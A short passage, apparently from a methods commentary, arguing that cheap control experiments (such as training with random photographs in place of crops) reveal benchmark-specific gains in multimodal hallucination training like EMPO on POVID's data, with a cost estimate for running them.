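| 0–20% crop | 2.96 | 27.0 |

Random photographs produced three quarters of the improvement that cropping did on MMHal-Bench, but none of it on Object HalBench. A developer who tested only on MMHal-Bench might have concluded that almost any other photograph would be good enough.

These controls are cheap by the standards of model training. Wu and colleagues trained EMPO on POVID's data in four hours on eight A100 GPUs, which would cost about $64 at $2 per GPU-hour. Four of the controls require training, and running each of them three times with different random seeds would cost about $770 at that price.
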